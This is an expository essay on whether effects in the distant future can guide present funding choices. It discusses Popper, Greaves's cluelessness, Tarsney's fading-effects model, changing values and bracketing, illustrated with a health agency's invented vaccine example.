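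The people who make such an assessment have values too, and a formal review can give a weak vision publicity it would not otherwise get. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because an early assessment has little evidence to work with. The gene therapy panel of 1995 did much of what Grin and Grunwald later recommended. It separated the promise from the results and advised the NIH to do more basic research on gene delivery and on the diseases themselves, rather than give up, but by then doctors had been running trials for five years.

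## Can effects in the distant future decide a choice made today?

A treatment, a law or a dam may affect people for centuries, but the health agency's payoff table covers only twenty years. If later effects count as much as early ones, they could outweigh everything in the table, so the agency needs to know whether it can say anything useful about them.

### Popper's argument

Karl Popper thought that nobody could predict the long run of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist could work out its course. He first published the text as articles in 1944 and 1945, and later admitted that they had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. In the preface to the book he offered a refutation:

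1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can predict events as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The first premise is hard to deny. Popper points out that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept it. The second premise seems right about the content of a discovery, because nobody can fully describe a discovery without making it. But people can sometimes predict what new knowledge will achieve before they have it, as Gordon Moore did with computer chips.

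The step to the third line is also weaker than it looks. New knowledge changes some parts of history far more than others, and Popper accepted that his conclusion covers only developments that depend on new knowledge. He was arguing against predicting a single course of history, so his argument does not rule out assigning probabilities to several possible courses.

If the argument is right, a research funder cannot choose projects by the discoveries they will make. The usual reply is that a funder can foresee which problems will matter without foreseeing their solutions. The Environment Agency knows that the Thames will rise, though it has not chosen a barrier. A health agency can expect another epidemic and pay people to prepare for it without knowing which vaccine design will work.

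This is a good reply, but new knowledge creates problems as well as solving them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the threats to humanity's survival that most worry people today were largely unimaginable a century ago, because they come from later technology. A funder in 1926 could have foreseen that people would still catch infectious diseases, but not that they would need to protect computer networks. The reply therefore works best for problems caused by slow-changing things such as the human body or the sea.

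### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised a different difficulty, which philosophers call *cluelessness*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument. Many acts change who is born, directly or through a long chain of causes, and the effects then spread with no obvious end. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If consequences decide which act is right, we seem to have no idea which acts are right.

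Even a trivial act can affect the distant future. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who helps an old woman across a road and so delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help.

Greaves argues that such effects neither die away nor cancel out, because the number of people affected grows with each generation and random effects rarely add up to zero. If each of n independent effects adds or subtracts one point with equal probability, the total is on average about 0.8 × √n away from zero, which is 8 points after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 per cent sure that helping the woman will make the world better in the end.

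The distant effects of helping a stranger cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The two stories get the same probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past.

A research funder faces this kind of cluelessness when it chooses between two equally good laboratories in different cities. The choice will change who meets whom, and might even lead to a war in 200 years, but the funder has no reason to think that choosing one city makes war more likely than choosing the other. It can ignore that possibility and pick the cheaper laboratory.

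Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The rule can contradict itself. Someone about to see a book of unknown colour could give red a probability of a half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or a tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this defeats only an unrestricted version of the rule. Statisticians rely on something like it to interpret medical trials, and the stories about the old woman match each other exactly, unlike "red" and "not red". *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between these simple cases and more complex ones, and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

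Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are reasons to expect one option to have much better remote effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent among young children. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for generations, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Free nets from abroad might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply assume that they cancel out.

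The health agency could face the same difficulty with its vaccine platform. After the first twenty years, the platform's methods might help doctors stop epidemics, or help someone design a dangerous virus. Suppose the later effects are worth +1,000 points in the first case and −1,000 in the second, that q is the probability of the first, and that the vaccine has no such effects. (All these figures are invented.) The expected value of the platform is then

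45 + 1,000q − 1,000 × (1 − q) = 2,000q − 955.

The platform beats the vaccine's 52.5 points if q is above about 0.504. An agency that sets q at 0.50 should fund the vaccine, and one that sets it at 0.51 should fund the platform, though it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities.

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies to Lenman that this kind of pessimism goes too far. She argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people should adopt strategies based on them. This helps a funder with a record of similar projects, but such records cover decades at most, so they cannot show which patterns do well over centuries.

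### How quickly effects fade

Even a clearly good effect may not last. Tarsney studies this to test *longtermism*, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. He considers work aimed at a lasting improvement, and supposes that chance events end the difference it makes at a yearly rate r. Some of these events destroy the improvement, and others would have brought it about anyway. For example, a campaign for a new law stops making a difference when a later parliament repeals the law, or when the country would have passed it without the campaign.

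If r is constant, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). For a benefit worth 1 a year, adding up the expected benefit over all future years gives

∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r.

| Yearly rate r | Expected total | Share that comes after year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% |

Whether effects in the distant future can decide a choice made today depends on the discount rate. At 0.1 per cent a year, most of the value comes after everyone who made the decision has died, while at 10 per cent the distant future hardly matters, however long it is.

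The model can change the health agency's ranking over much shorter periods. Suppose each project brings another 1 point a year after year 20. The vaccine's benefit ends at a rate of 20 per cent a year because the virus changes, the platform's at 10 per cent and basic immunology's at 2 per cent. This adds 5, 10 and 50 points, for totals of 57.5, 55 and 83, so the agency should fund immunology. But immunology's rate could be far higher if other laboratories would soon make the same discoveries, and above about 4 per cent the vaccine is the best choice again.

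Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health work, which would give people about 10,000 more years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance through research on new pathogens. He deliberately assumes that the money would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity then lives 6 billion healthy years each year, the expected gain is 0.00012 healthy years per year. For the total gain to reach 10,000, the difference has to last more than 80 million years on average, which requires r to be below about 0.000000012.

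Other assumptions give very different thresholds. If people settle other stars and their numbers grow with the space available, the research is the better choice as long as r is below about 0.000135, which is one such event every 7,400 years. If people stay in the Solar System but the money has 5,000 times the effect and each year has 100 times as much value, the threshold is 0.006. Tarsney considers these assumptions plausible too.

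The answer also changes when the funder is unsure about r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The expected total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 505, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Someone who used the average rate of 5.05 per cent would get only about 20. Tarsney finds that small probabilities of low rates and of very large future populations are enough to make the work on extinction far more valuable in expectation. But its advantage may then depend on several assumptions whose joint probability is 1 in a billion billion or less. He is uneasy about basing the choice on such a small probability, and he leaves open whether people should.

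The model assumes precise probabilities, measures value by the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, and holds r constant over time and across the funder's options. It also assumes that the funder knows the change is for the better. If the funder has no idea whether it is, a low r makes the problem worse, because a harmful effect would last as long as a good one.

### When later people want different things

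A project can also deliver its intended benefit and still be judged harmful later, because people's values change. In the 1960s, American army engineers began turning the winding Kissimmee River in Florida into a straight canal to prevent floods. The canal carried the water as intended, but in 1999 the engineers started filling in parts of it because many people now wanted the wetlands back.

The simplest response is to judge by present values anyway. Officials know roughly what their citizens want, and have to justify the spending to them. But officials who did this a century ago would have given almost no weight to wetlands, and there is little reason to think values have stopped changing.

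Officials could instead predict what later people will value, but values depend partly on knowledge, so Popper's argument applies here too. Nobody could value the ozone layer before scientists had discovered it. Present choices also shape later values. Residents may grow up to like driving if their city builds wide roads, or to like walking if it makes the centre car-free, so their approval would show little about whether either choice was a good idea.

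Even a correct prediction may not be a good reason to act. If the health agency expected people in 2080 to care less about the poor, it would not have to care less about them now. Predictions deserve more weight when they concern how later people will want to live their own lives, for example whether old people will prefer to be treated at home.

An agency that is unsure about later values might try to average over them, but then it has to measure them all on one scale. Tarsney notes that if a theory adds up everyone's welfare, it implies astronomical amounts of value in the far future. On most natural scales, that theory will outweigh all the others, even if the agency thinks it is very unlikely to be right.

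The third possibility is to leave later people able to choose. Suppose the agency thinks there is an even chance that later people will value its immunology research at 33 points, as now, or at twice that. The average is 49.5, which is less than the vaccine's 52.5, so the agency should still fund the vaccine. If it could learn their values first, it would expect 0.5 × 52.5 + 0.5 × 66 = 59.25 points, and waiting would be worthwhile if the delay reduced that value by less than about 11 per cent. But the agency can't find out in advance what people in 2080 will value, so a more realistic option is to pay for things that people with many different aims could use, such as training, records and stored samples.

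American army pathologists kept lung tissue from soldiers who died in the influenza pandemic of 1918. In the 1990s, researchers used methods nobody in 1918 could have described to recover pieces of the virus's genes from that tissue. The pathologists had cheaply preserved an option for later people without predicting its use, but later people may also misuse the options they are left. In 2005, scientists used the gene sequence to rebuild the virus, and others objected that this could help someone start a new pandemic.

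### Acting without knowing

One response to complex cluelessness is to make a best guess and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, sees nothing wrong with giving a single probability while adding that it is deeply uncertain, and does not consider this false precision. The health agency could settle on a q of 0.5, note that a little evidence might change it, and fund the vaccine. This approach always lets the agency reach a decision. Critics reply that the decision is arbitrary, since the agency has no more reason to choose 0.50 than 0.51.

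Greaves explores keeping a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Suppose the agency accepts every q between 0.4 and 0.6. The platform's expected value then runs from −155 to +245, compared with 52.5 for the vaccine. The maximality rule permits an option unless some other option is better on every probability in the set, so the agency may fund either project. This seems honest but gives very little guidance. Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that someone who accepts imprecise probabilities and this rule cannot even justify preferring a charity that gives out bednets to one that grants wishes to sick children. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both gives serious weight to the far future and accounts for how little people know about it.

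Many consequences of a choice have not occurred to anyone. *Cluelessness*, by Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people should not treat the unknown good and bad effects as equal, since learning of a new effect should change their view of the rest. This argument is not decisive on its own, because someone who knows nothing about a coin can give heads a probability of 0.5 and still revise it after the first toss. His *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* makes the stronger argument that people cannot trust an intuition that a plan does better than chance, because they have repeatedly found considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one.

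Others propose "bracketing", or setting aside, the effects the agency is clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions. In the "bottom-up" version, the agency ignores each person for whom it cannot tell which option is better, and decides by the rest. In the "top-down" version, it looks for the largest groups of people for whom it can reach an overall verdict. The paper argues that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits. If the agency cannot tell what the platform would do for anyone after year 20, it returns to its original table and funds the vaccine.

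This fits common sense, but both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A person with such preferences might pay for each exchange and end up with the option they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to a series of choices avoids these losses. The bottom-up version can also favour an option even when a different one would turn out better whatever happened.

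In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for answers to DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, all of whom had written on cluelessness. They said the essays had not significantly changed their minds and withheld a special prize of up to $50,000.

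Elliott Thornley won first place by arguing that we can rule out some options even when our probabilities are imprecise. Suppose option X is worth 100 points on one acceptable set of probabilities and nothing on another, Y is worth nothing on the first and 100 on the second, and Z is worth 40 on both. Z is never the best, and tossing a coin to choose between X and Y is worth 50 on either set, so nobody should choose Z. One judge objected that this gives little support to the remaining options, since the best option on one set of probabilities may be terrible on another.

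Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing a yes-or-no verdict with degrees of preference. In one of his formulas, the agency takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the vaccine and the platform this is (52.5 − 45) / (0 + 200), or about 0.04. A result of 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlapped, so the agency has a very slight reason to prefer the vaccine. But the figure depends on the limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and another judge doubted that anyone could say where such limits lie.

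The other essay in second place defended bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. A judge found this persuasive but doubted that it would settle real choices. Bednets seem likely to help some people in the far future and harm others, so an agency that considers people one by one may not be able to set the far future aside.

Vinding also suggested resources that people can put to many uses, and research to improve the estimates. A trained immunologist could serve a government whether it cares most about the old, the poor or scientific understanding, which makes training a good hedge against a change of values. It is a weaker answer to cluelessness, because the same immunologist could help to make a dangerous virus, and the agency still has to judge whether benefit or harm is more likely.

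Greaves points out that governments face the same kind of problem when they decide whether to raise taxes or go to war, as do individuals when they choose a job. Most accept some arbitrariness and decide. Perhaps they should worry more, but a funder that refused to act until it resolved its cluelessness would also be making a choice with unknown effects on the distant future.
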